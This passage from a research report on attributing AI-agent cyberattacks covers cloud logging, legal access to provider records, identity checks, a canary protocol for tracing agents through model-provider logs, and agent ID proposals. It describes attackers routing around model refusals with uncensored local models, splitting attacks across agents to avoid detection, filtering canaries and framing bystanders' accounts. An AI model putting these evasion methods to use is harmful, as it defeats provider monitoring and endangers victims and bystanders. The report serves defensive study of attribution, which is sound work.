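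| Thai finance ministry (Hunt.io) | Three open directories | Server's history and location, language | Probably a Chinese speaker, with low to medium confidence |
| exploit_agent (Google) | Code, and a server the attackers used | Russian comments | Russian speakers, no group or state named |
| CyberStrikeAI (TrendAI) | Exposed server | Little, because the platform wrote the reports | No operator named |

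In all five cases, analysts obtained files from the attacker's side. Operators who don't expose their files are much less likely to appear in reports like these, so the reports make attribution look easier than it is.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 operators, 20 of them careless. Analysts find the servers of ten careless operators and identify eight of the people behind them. They also notice attacks by four of the 80 careful operators but identify none of the four. The published reports then cover 14 operators, eight of them identified, which is a success rate of 57 per cent, although analysts have identified only 8 per cent of all operators.

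An operator that hides its use of AI from model providers can still be identified. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group it links to China, of setting up an open-weight model inside cloud systems the group had broken into. This hid the group's use of AI from model providers and put the computing on victims' machines. Google still connected the activity with a group it was already tracking.

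Careful operators can also get caught. The one in Zhuhai had taken several precautions, but the agent undid them by choosing the wrong directory. Unit 42 points out that this evidence would not have existed if a person had been doing the work. Any operator who gives an agent wide permissions risks this kind of mistake, although a better harness could prevent it by keeping the agent away from personal files.

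Operators who avoid hosted models currently have to accept lower quality. Commercial models repeatedly refused to carry out BOSSAI's attacks, so the operator switched to local models with their safety training removed. Acronis found that these were less effective, lacked computing power and made errors that complicated the operator's work. Better open-weight models would make it easier to run attacks privately, and would probably make fewer of the mistakes that expose an operation to analysts.

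## What cloud providers record and who can obtain it

An operator who keeps their own files off the internet still needs computers to attack from, and many operators rent them from cloud companies. These companies have records about their customers that the customers can't erase. Investigators can use the records to trace a machine to an account, and sometimes the account to a person, but only if the company made the relevant records, still has them, and is willing or legally required to hand them over.

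### Layers of records

Account and billing data show who opened an account, how they pay and which IP addresses they log in from. Control-plane logs record a customer's requests to the cloud, such as creating a machine or deleting a disk, and the login used for each one. Network flow logs, which customers usually have to switch on, list the addresses, ports and times of connections between machines, but not the data sent. Logs inside a machine or container record which programs ran there and what commands someone typed.

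Suppose an agent creates a cloud server at 09:00, breaks into a company from it at 09:05 and deletes it at 09:10. The control-plane log records the creation and the deletion. A flow log, if the account had one, shows a connection to the victim at 09:05. The record of the commands was on the server's disk and was deleted with it, unless the account holder had copied it elsewhere, which an attacker has no reason to do. Investigators may be able to prove which account owned the server, but they have to rely on the victim's logs to learn what it did.

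Deleting a container also deletes its logs, according to k8s-info's *Logging Architecture*, a guide to the container-management software Kubernetes. The usual fix is to run a program on each host machine that copies the logs to permanent storage. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, lists events from short-lived machines and containers as a separate type of cloud log for defenders to analyse.

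### What customers get without asking

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure both give customers 90 days of control-plane logs without any set-up. Most other logs exist only if the customer has switched them on. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a US government rule, required federal agencies to enable Google Cloud's logging of reads and writes.

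| Log | Example of what it records | Without any set-up | To get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS management events | Someone creates a storage area or a login | 90 days, free | Create a trail or event data store, which keeps a continuing record |
| AWS data events | Someone reads a stored file | Nothing | Add the storage area to a trail, possibly at extra cost |
| Azure activity log | Someone starts a virtual machine | 90 days | Export it, for up to two years in Azure's own log service |
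| Azure resource logs | Someone fetches a password from a key vault | Nothing | Create a diagnostic setting |
| Google Cloud data access logs | Someone reads or changes stored data | Mostly nothing | Enable logging of reads and writes |

The default logs mainly record changes. Microsoft notes that Azure's activity log doesn't usually capture read operations, and AWS customers have to turn on the equivalent records themselves. The default logs can help a company find out who deleted its database, but they are much less useful against a spy, who may only read data.

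The default logs are hard to tamper with, though. An intruder who takes over an administrator's login can't edit or delete entries in Azure's activity log. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes its 90-day record as immutable and independent of any trail the customer has set up, so an intruder can't remove that record by switching off the customer's trail.

But a search of the AWS record covers only one account and one region (a group of data centres, such as those in Ireland) at a time, so somebody has to look in the right place. The search can also filter by only one attribute besides time. An intruder could use a stolen login to start machines in a region where the customer has never had any, and the customer would have no reason to check the entries there. Exporting the logs to one place solves this, but the customer has to do it before the attack. Microsoft's *Diagnostic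 settings and resource logs* gives longer retention and more complex searches as reasons to export Azure's logs too.

### The victim's logs and the host's logs

The table lists only what a customer can see about its own account. An attack usually involves at least two accounts, the victim's and the one the attacker used, and they may be with different cloud providers. The victim's logs contain the attacking machine's address, but the records of who created that machine are in the other account, where the victim can't see them. In the marimo intrusion, for example, Amazon's logs could show requests arriving from Cloudflare's addresses but not which of Cloudflare's customers had sent them.

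Cloud companies also have records that they don't show to customers. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department in 2023 that some of what it knew about an intrusion came from logs that only its internal teams could see. The retention periods in the table are therefore a good guide to what a victim can look up, but not to what police might get from the attacker's host. AWS lets customers view 90 days of records but may keep them longer itself, while Microsoft deletes Azure's activity log entries after 90 days.

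The host's records can also point to the wrong person. If an attacker works through another customer's account, the name, payment card and usual login addresses all belong to that customer. If the attacker used a stolen login, the control-plane log may contain the address they connected from, though this could be a relay. If the attacker never logged in, the log may not contain even that. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into the Modal customer's sandbox through the customer's own application, so to the host it looked like the customer was running code through an application it had set up for that purpose.

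The bystander is then best placed to help, because they can tell which activity wasn't theirs. But they may not know anything is wrong until they see an unusual bill, and some of the logs could be gone by then.

### Storm-0558 and the log that cost extra

In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials for weeks. One victim caught them only because it had paid for a type of log that most victims didn't have. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major cyber incidents. From May 2023 the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

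When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, a 2016 key that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021, so it could sign its own tokens and didn't need anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let the group open business and government mailboxes as well.

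The MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to messages in a mailbox, recorded what happened next. The State Department had written its own alarm rule for this log, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi, to detect programs that didn't normally open its mailboxes. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the entries contained an unexpected application identifier. The alarm went off on 16 June. It had given false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

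Microsoft sold access to MailItemsAccessed as part of a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had bought it. Even with the same licence, a smaller organisation might well have missed the intrusion. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few organisations analysed this very large log in any detail, and the State Department had three years' experience with suspicious mailbox access when it wrote its rules.

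Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the other victims, but it couldn't supply the earlier data because it had never collected it. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had accessed the department's data on 21 June, but later logs dated the first access to 6 June. Britain's NCSC couldn't verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims hadn't had the extra logging either.

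Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft's standard retention period for logs was 30 days. The State Department reported the intrusion on 16 June, so the oldest logs would have dated from about 17 May, very close to the published start.

Microsoft identified the group by recognising infrastructure that it associated with Storm-0558, so the identification did not depend on the premium log. The US government also sent a legal demand to an American company that was renting a server to the hackers. The government had an image of the server's disk by 21 June, six days after the State Department first noticed unusual activity. The image contained details of the group's intrusion attempts, and investigators used it to find another compromised account.

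Storm-0558 had made this easier than usual. Microsoft believes that the group had earlier used more sophisticated covert networks but lost them when someone disrupted its infrastructure. In 2023 it sometimes used servers near its targets, probably so that its traffic would look normal. An American server helps an attacker blend in with American traffic, but it is also subject to American legal orders.

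Gaps in Microsoft's own logs were a bigger problem. The company drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key but had no records that could show which was right. In September 2023 it said the most probable source was a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It had not found any dump that contained the key, and it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. Investigators could be confident about who was responsible without knowing how the group had got the key.

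Microsoft stopped charging for the extra logs in July 2023, after lawmakers rebuked it, according to CIO Dive. By then, CISA had copied the group's method as closely as it could without the key and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. That is a strong argument for free logs, since every victim would have had the evidence. In nonbinding recommendations, the Cyber Safety Review Board said all cloud companies should log every access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and keep those logs for at least six months at no extra charge. It also said they should keep records of access to signing keys for at least two years after the key expires.

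### How long US agencies must keep logs

The US government had tried to fix the problem for its own agencies two years before Storm-0558. Young's memo, known as M-21-31, followed the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which hackers got into agencies through widely used software. It required agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, the first 12 in storage that staff could use immediately and the rest in cheaper storage. These included AWS control-plane and flow logs and container logs. Full recordings of network traffic take up so much space that agencies had to keep them for only 72 hours.

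Young also put Microsoft's audit logs "w/ Advanced Audit Features" in the top-priority category of logs, which agencies were supposed to be keeping by August 2022. The Commerce Department appears to have missed that deadline, because it didn't have the premium licence in June 2023. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 20 of 23 agencies did not meet the memo's requirements in time.

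Memo M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), replaced M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. Vought wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs of no clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months after their creation and retrievable for at least a year. Neither memo covers national security systems.

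Agencies must reach the "Advanced" level of the memo's logging maturity scale within 320 days of new technical guidance from CISA. That guidance came out in August 2026, so the deadline falls around the middle of 2027. But the Advanced level requires only three months of searchable logs. The memo elsewhere calls six months a minimum, but requires it only at the next level up, which has no deadline. CyberScoop quotes one observer who praised the new memo and another who questioned the harm of scrapping the old one before all its replacements were ready.

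A shorter retention period matters most for attacks that go unnoticed for long. Some attack domains exist for more than a year before a security tool flags them. An agency that had contacted such a domain in its first weeks would still have the record under the old rule but might not under the new one.

Keeping logs longer helps little if they are unusable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes CISA's warning that a log can be useless in an incident if it arrives late, lacks detail or has unreliable timestamps. Timestamps are especially important for attribution because home internet addresses change hands so quickly. CISA also wants agencies to treat anything an AI system infers from logs as derived data and to preserve its link to the original entry. Hugging Face's reconstruction used a language model to analyse thousands of actions, so evidence of this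 kind will become common. An investigator who can't get back to the original entries would struggle to defend the model's interpretation if someone disputed it.

Both memos cover the logs of potential victims. They don't apply to the small hosting company that rents a server to an attacker, and no general US law requires such companies to keep their customers' connection records.

### Getting records from a provider

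In the US, police usually begin with a preservation request. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a provider that receives one must keep the records it already has for 90 days, and police can renew the request for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval, so this is the quickest way to stop records from expiring. The request doesn't require the provider to hand anything over, and it can't bring back deleted records. Police can then use a subpoena to get a customer's name, payment details and connection times. More detailed records generally require a court order, and the contents of a disk require a warrant.

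These rules can also delay help for victims. Some of the personal accounts that Storm-0558 read belonged to government employees, and Microsoft could not at first name them to their agencies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft suggested that the government get a warrant. The FBI received a list of affected accounts and their owners' details on 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department had reported the intrusion.

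If the provider is in another country, investigators traditionally use mutual legal assistance, in which their government asks the other country's authorities to obtain the records under their own law and send them back. This commonly takes months. To reduce the risk of losing records in the meantime, members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, run 24-hour contact points that can request urgent preservation, which lasts at least 60 days.

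The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, removes some of these steps. A provider subject to US law must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. The act also lets the US make agreements under which another country's authorities can send orders directly to American providers. The US has such agreements with Britain and Australia. Neither provision helps with a hosting company that has no connection to the US.

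The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, goes further within Europe. A prosecutor or judge in one member state can send an order directly to a provider in another, or to a foreign provider that offers services in the EU. The provider must produce the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, which they can extend by 30. It is too early to tell how often providers will meet these deadlines. The orders are for criminal cases, so an intelligence agency that wants to name a sponsor without prosecuting anyone can't use them.

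Slow answers do the most damage when an attack passes through several companies, because investigators can request urgent preservation only from the hosts they already know about. For example, an attack might pass through two hosts in different countries, each of which deletes its logs after 90 days. The victim notices the attack on day 20, and investigators have the first host preserve its logs that day. If that host takes five months to answer, investigators don't learn who the second host is until day 170, 80 days after its logs were deleted.

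Attackers can exploit this by routing traffic through countries that cooperate slowly or not at all. Disposable machines make this almost free, and an agent could choose a new combination of countries for every victim. But an attacker who connects to the victim from a distant country won't look local unless they add a relay nearby, which may be within reach of the victim's police.

### Checking who cloud customers are

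Even a prompt answer from a provider is of limited use if the customer gave a false name. On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's stated reason was that foreign hackers had used American cloud services for espionage, theft and attacks on critical infrastructure (Friedman, 2024, *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers*).

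Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, was about attackers' use of cloud services. The second was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is why the proposal also covered foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump signed the first order at the end of his first term and revoked the second in January 2025. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in a database of AI policy, still described the rule as proposed and not enacted.

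The main argument for such a rule is that it would make accounts harder to replace. Currently, an attacker may return under a new name the day after a provider suspends their account. If every account needed a convincing identity, an operator who wanted a hundred accounts would need a hundred identities, and each would be another chance to make a mistake that investigators could follow.

The most obvious objection is cost. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, compare the proposed checks with those that banks carry out and call them potentially burdensome. They also note that the department defined cloud services broadly enough to include content delivery networks, proxies and services that look up domain names. These services can have huge numbers of customers who pay very little, so a check that costs a few dollars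 could cost more than a customer brings in. A narrower rule would be cheaper, but it would leave out services that attackers use to hide, such as the proxies that relayed the traffic in many of the intrusions described above.

The privacy problem with identity checks is harder to settle. Providers would have to collect identity documents from many people to find a few attackers, and a thief who broke into a provider could steal all the documents. Some customers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as people who rent servers to get around censorship at home. Limiting the checks to foreigners wouldn't spare Americans, because providers would have to ask every customer's nationality, and an attacker could claim to be American.

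Many customers buy from a reseller, which rents computing power in bulk and sells it on, so the cloud company's records identify only the reseller. The proposal covered foreign resellers of American services for this reason. But a US agency would have trouble inspecting a small reseller abroad and would mostly have to rely on the American provider to cut it off. Until then, attackers would have good reason to seek out the reseller with the weakest checks.

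For attribution, the main objection to identity checks is that they establish who opened an account, not who is using it. SystemBC runs mainly on servers that its operators have hijacked, and OpenAI's agents worked through strangers' accounts. In both cases, passport checks would have given investigators more reliable records of the account holders, not the attackers. Stricter checks could also push more attackers towards stolen accounts, which lead investigators to bystanders, whereas an account opened under a false name may at least contain a real payment or login address.

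However, the owner of a stolen account can notice the activity and change the password, so an attacker who needs the same server for months would be safer renting one. Identity checks would therefore probably help most in exposing an attacker's longer-lived infrastructure, such as control servers and machines that run a private model, but they would do little about a sandbox that an agent uses for ten minutes.

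## Tracing an attack through the AI model provider's logs

Investigators who find the agent's calls to a hosted model can trace the attack to an account without tracing the attacking machines, because those calls go through a customer account whichever machines the attack comes from.

### What the provider's log contains

Suppose an agent requests the login page of a company's website. The server sends the page, the harness passes it to the model, and the model replies with a command, perhaps to try a default password. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the text of each call and labels it with a session and an account, so the login page is in its log. But the provider has no reason to connect that page with an attack, and it may be running thousands of other sessions at the same time.

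Prompts can reveal much more about an operator than the attack does. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs and other files that Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from attackers' machines. One operator wrote working notes in French. Another gave orders in colloquial Turkish, which Talos treats as strong evidence of the person's language and weaker evidence of their location. A third mentioned a website in their prompts, and its registration records matched a business that people had complained about since 2009. When attackers use hosted tools, the provider would receive most of this text, and it also has their payment and login records, which Talos didn't have.

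Providers also search their own logs for attackers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their behaviour to all 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue. It chose accounts it knew a lot about, so the study shows how much a log can contain but doesn't measure how often a provider notices an attack.

Attackers can make this kind of search harder by dividing up the work. Biasini describes Hephaestus, a toolkit that splits an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents so that no single request looks like part of an intrusion. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted these requests. A victim's report avoids this problem because the victim already knows an attack happened and only needs the provider to find the matching session.

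### Planting text for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two halves of the evidence with a canary, distinctive content that an investigator plants where the agent will read it. The idea builds on honeytokens, such as a fake password that raises an alarm when a thief tries to use it. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (Weinberg, 2025) argues that such traps work only if the thief handles the bait without noticing it and a signal can get back to the defender. An agent's harness sends the bait to the provider in normal operation, so the defender needs no signal from the attacker's computer. The defender also stays on its own systems, which avoids much of the legal risk of breaking into an attacker's.

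The protocol has four steps:

1. An investigator works out what the agent reads, and plants a canary there without telling anyone what it is. The investigator could belong to the police, a platform's abuse team or another body that providers have agreed to deal with.
2. The investigator records when the agent read the canary, for example from the web server's log.
3. The investigator sends the canary to each participating provider with a narrow time window, which allows for delays and for clocks that disagree. The provider searches only the sessions that were active in that window.
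4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can warn, slow down or suspend the account itself, or return the result to the investigator, who may need a legal order to get the customer's name.

Planting a canary is easiest when the agent answers messages, as a scam chatbot does, because the investigator can write to it. An agent that breaks into computers chooses where to go, so the investigator has to predict its path. If it is working through a range of addresses in order, the next machine is a good place for a canary. If it picks victims by type, such as hospitals, it may never reach the hospital that has the canary. After a wrong guess, the provider has no canary to find in its logs, but nobody is falsely incriminated.

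Some victims may not need to plant a canary. Chocron and colleagues count any long enough piece of the agent's input as a canary if no other session in the window contains it. Many web pages include a random code for each visitor, so a victim that keeps a copy of what its server sent could supply one of those codes after the attack. The provider would still need to have logged the session, and investigators would have to ask before the retention period ended.

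### Exact strings

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a long random identifier or a made-up reference code. The provider finds it with an ordinary text search, and the search time grows with the number of sessions in the window, not with the size of the whole log.

Chocron and colleagues tested their protocol on agents that chat, agents that collect web pages and agents that hack websites. The hacking agent is the closest to the intrusions in this report. It ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and had up to 20 turns to find a hidden text on each of 15 purpose-built websites. No real provider took part, and the researchers searched collections of sessions and documents they had assembled themselves.

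When the operator did nothing to hide, the search recovered every code in the conversations and every identifier in the hacking test. Some agents strip or summarise a page before the model reads it, and whether a canary reaches the model then depends on its position in the page. Filenames and visible identifiers usually survive because the agent may need them, while filters often remove identifiers in hidden tags.

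An operator who expects canaries can put a filter between the outside world and the model. In the researchers' tests, the agent's success rate on the hacking challenges was 46 per cent without a filter, 27 per cent with one that removed anything resembling a tracking code, and 9 per cent with one that looked specifically for canaries.

That probably exaggerates how much filtering would hamper a competent attacker. The filter was a second copy of the same small model, and it kept damaging content it was told to preserve. An ordinary program could replace every random-looking string with a substitute, then restore the original whenever the agent used the substitute, with very little loss. The researchers recommend exact strings only for operators who aren't trying to hide, such as the owner of a badly configured agent.

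### Properties instead of strings

To trace operators who are hiding, the researchers use semantic canaries, which are recognisable properties of the content, such as a web page that reads like the site of a small local business, a forum or a casino. Rewording a casino page can remove an exact string, but the page still reads like a casino site. The provider detects each property with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise it.

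Many innocent sessions will contain casino pages, so a single property is not enough to identify the attacker's session. The investigator therefore picks k properties at random from a longer list, writes them into the content and keeps the choice secret. The provider reports a session only if it finds at least m of the k properties in it.

An illustration shows how much the choice of m and k matters. If each property occurs in 10 per cent of sessions, independently of the others, the chance that an innocent session contains at least 3 of 5 is

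10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 86 sessions in every 10,000. A 7-of-9 rule would wrongly match only about 0.03 in 10,000.

A strict rule is easier to evade, though, because the attacker only has to remove a few properties. Suppose the list has 28 properties, as in the web and hacking tests, and the attacker, not knowing which ones the investigator planted, uses a filter that completely removes 14 of the 28. The paper gives a formula for the chance that the attacker escapes.

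| Rule | Innocent sessions matched, per 10,000 | Chance that the attacker escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 86 | 50% |
| 4 of 9 | 83 | 21% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03 | 95% |

The 3-of-5 and 4-of-9 rules flag about the same number of innocent sessions, but the 4-of-9 rule is much harder to escape, so planting more properties is worthwhile if the page has room.

### How well it worked

The communication test used 200,000 synthetic conversations, about 180,000 of them unmarked. For the web test, the researchers marked pages from a sample of 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. The hacking test was far smaller, with 150 unmarked sessions for measuring false matches. The results below are for five planted properties.

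| Agent | Rule | Found when the operator did nothing | Found after rewording | Found after replacing properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The rewording filter did not have the list of properties, while the replacing filter had the whole list and tried to change each property it found into a different one. The replacing filter failed on the web pages because a page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, but it worked well on short chat messages.

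The detection rates may be too high because, in the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and so gave the classifiers more text. The researchers didn't compare examples of equal length. The percentages in the hacking row also appear to come from only 28 marked sessions, so each session changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

False matches are a bigger problem. If a provider had 10,000 similar sessions in the window, a search would return about 360 innocent ones in the hacking case and 1,060 in the web case. An average unmarked hacking session triggered 6.3 of the 28 classifiers, or about 22 per cent. If the classifiers fired independently, a 4-of-5 rule would wrongly match about 1 per cent of sessions, not 3.6 per cent. The rate is higher because properties tend to occur together. For example, a plumber's website is also a local business's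 website. The paper acknowledges that this can happen and gives no general guarantee about false matches.

Stricter rules reduce the number of false matches. With a 6-of-9 rule in the chat test, the provider found 79 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2 per cent of the others, or 20 in 10,000. The protocol searches only what the model read, but the log also records what the model wrote. A reviewer at the provider could shorten the list of matches by comparing that output with the commands the victim reports. A session in which the model read the planted page and then wrote those commands is almost certainly the one used in the attack.

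### What evasion costs the attacker

Chocron and colleagues argue that an attacker can't remove semantic canaries without removing information that the agent needs. Their chat test partly supports this. With nine planted properties, the replacing filter more than doubled the length of the messages and lost about a quarter of the names and numbers in them, yet the provider still found 84.7 per cent of the marked conversations.

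The evidence from the hacking test is weaker. Replacing properties cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent when six were planted and from 31 to 9 per cent when seven were. When five were planted, the agent did slightly better with the filter than without it, so these small samples are noisy. The researchers also protected the forms and links that the agent needed to solve each challenge, and planted the properties outside them. An attacker could write a filter that keeps forms, links and error messages and drops most of the rest. This might remove many of the canaries with little harm to the agent's performance, although some attacks depend on clues in the ordinary text.

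An attacker who has the list of properties can also discard every page or conversation that contains too many of them. But the attacker doesn't know which ones the investigator planted, so has to count them all. At the strict settings that the paper reports, this means discarding 84 per cent of unmarked chats, 46 per cent of unmarked web pages and 43 per cent of unmarked hacking sessions. That loss would be ruinous for a spy who wants one ministry's files, but would matter much less to someone like the operator in Zhuhai, whose agent had found more than 25,000 possible targets and could move on to the next one.

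Dividing an attack among many agents could also make it harder to trace. The provider counts properties within one session, so if each agent reads a single page and reports back in a few words, the investigator has to put all the properties on every page.

### Attackers who run their own models

The protocol doesn't work on privately run models, so its value depends on how many attackers use hosted ones. The evidence on that is mixed.

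Several reports find that hosted models are popular with attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that state-backed and criminal groups were still using commercial models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites one hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models, which only their developers can run or license. But Talos studied the traces that cloud-based tools leave behind, so that result was almost inevitable.

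Discussions on criminal forums are a poor measure too. The security company CrowdStrike found that these forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 per cent more often than any other model, according to Transmit Security. The Qldr's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online* lists Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude as the next most discussed. Some of those mentions are complaints. ReliaQuest (2026) quotes one forum member who calls GPT models "unusable for a long time now" because of their safeguards.

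ReliaQuest concludes that criminals now prefer uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which are less capable but more predictable. Flashpoint, which collected more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026, found that attackers had easy access to open-source AI. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that much of the criminals' tooling has since disappeared from public view. None of these sources counts attacks, so the share of attacks that run on hosted models remains unknown.

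Attackers lose only a modest amount of capability by leaving hosted models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performs about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models keep improving, so attackers who wait half a year can do privately what once required a provider. Lawfare argued in mid-2026 that these models couldn't yet run fully automated campaigns on request but did speed up experts' work. State groups, the attackers a government most wants to identify, have plenty of experts.

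An attacker who uses an open-weight model may still go through a provider. Many people pay a company to run one for them, and the protocol covers those companies too. An attacker may also try a hosted model first. Biasini describes a Spanish-speaking operator who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack a Telegram app, then switched to an uncensored one that did it quickly. In a case like that, the first model's provider could have a record of who wanted to attack the app, even though the model refused.

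An unsuccessful search is therefore hard to interpret. The attacker may run a private model, use a provider that doesn't take part, or have filtered out the canary. The agent may also never have read the canary.

### Accounts that lead to somebody else

Even when the search finds an account, it may not belong to the attacker. According to Axios, some attackers in the Talos study appeared to be using AI accounts and access keys stolen from companies. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent built to take over AI models that their owners have left open to the internet. In that case the owner acts as the provider and may have kept no logs.

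Other attackers get accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6201, a group it links to China, try to use a script that gets past the checks against automated sign-ups, registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another such group, UNC5673, used relay software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one address. An agent behind such a relay might use a different account for each call.

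Pooling could also help investigators. A harness usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with each call, so once the agent has read a canary, the canary will appear in the logs of every account that handles a later call. A provider that finds the same random string in twelve accounts within a minute knows that they share a relay. It still has to find out who was using the relay, because a reseller may serve many unrelated customers.

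Some services are unlikely to answer a request from the police, such as Luciferus, an uncensored AI service that hackers can subscribe to through a forum (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*). But criminal services also need to keep track of their customers, and their systems can leak. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on one whose source code leaked. It had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid, and its advertised "hacker AI" was an ordinary open-weight Mistral model instructed to act without restrictions. Police who seized such a server could search its records as they would those of a botnet's control panel.

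### Who may ask for a search

The protocol has some privacy advantages. Providers search their own logs and send the investigator nothing from unrelated sessions, and ordinary customers don't have to identify their agents to every website they visit. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, to limit how many each body can make, and to keep records that an auditor can check.

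Their paper doesn't settle who would authorise those bodies, and the same search could be used for purposes other than tracing attacks. A government could plant a canary on an opposition website and ask providers which accounts had read it through an AI agent. A company could do the same to find out which journalist was researching it. Providers would have to demand evidence of an attack before searching, and they would face requests from many countries that define an attack differently. The protocol also requires them to hide each request from the customer to avoid warning a guilty one, so an innocent customer couldn't object until the provider acted.

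A match shows only that a session read the canary. An unrelated person's shopping agent might have visited the same page, or the victim's own staff might have pasted it into a hosted model while investigating, as Hugging Face's staff tried to do with their attack data. The narrow window excludes most such coincidences, but an attacker could still cause a false match deliberately by copying each page that the agent reads into some company's public customer-service chatbot. Any canary would then appear in the log under that company's account. This contradicts Chocron and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can't force an honest provider to return a false match.

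The standard of proof should therefore depend on how the match is used. Slowing an account for an hour does little harm if the match is wrong, so a fairly loose rule may be enough. Before a provider gives a customer's name to the police, or a government cites a match as evidence against another state, someone should check that the session also issued the commands the victim recorded.

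## Proposals to give AI agents verifiable identities

A canary can connect an agent with an account only after the agent has attracted attention. Several groups of researchers and engineers want agents to identify themselves from the start. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to number plates, which connect cars to their drivers through a registry. If this worked, a victim might find the operator's name in their own log, and investigators wouldn't have to collect records from several companies before those companies deleted them.

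Most of the proposals use digital signatures. Whoever runs the agent keeps a private key and signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the message but not who that was, so somebody also has to vouch for who holds the key.

### What an identity would bind together

An agent's identity could connect a running instance with its model and harness, its operator, and the authority the operator has given it.

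An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user and history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats a single chat session as an instance. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently if one has a malicious user or has read planted instructions, so an investigator would learn little from an ID that named only the product.

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can identify the model. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents running the same release share the same hash and version tag, so these narrow the search without singling out one agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses the agent's program as its identity. The operator passes a biometric check, and a cryptographic proof shows that the agent ran the registered code. The system is still a prototype.

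Linking an agent to its operator means checking a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, then attaching it to the agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when an investigation requires it, as internet providers do with customers' names.

The delegated authority is what the operator has allowed the agent to do, such as reading a calendar but not spending money. A record of it might help investigators judge the operator's intent. If an agent with permission only to check prices broke into a database, the record would support the operator's claim to have lost control of it, but only weakly, because a guilty operator can write innocent-looking permissions.

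### IDs from the company that runs the agent

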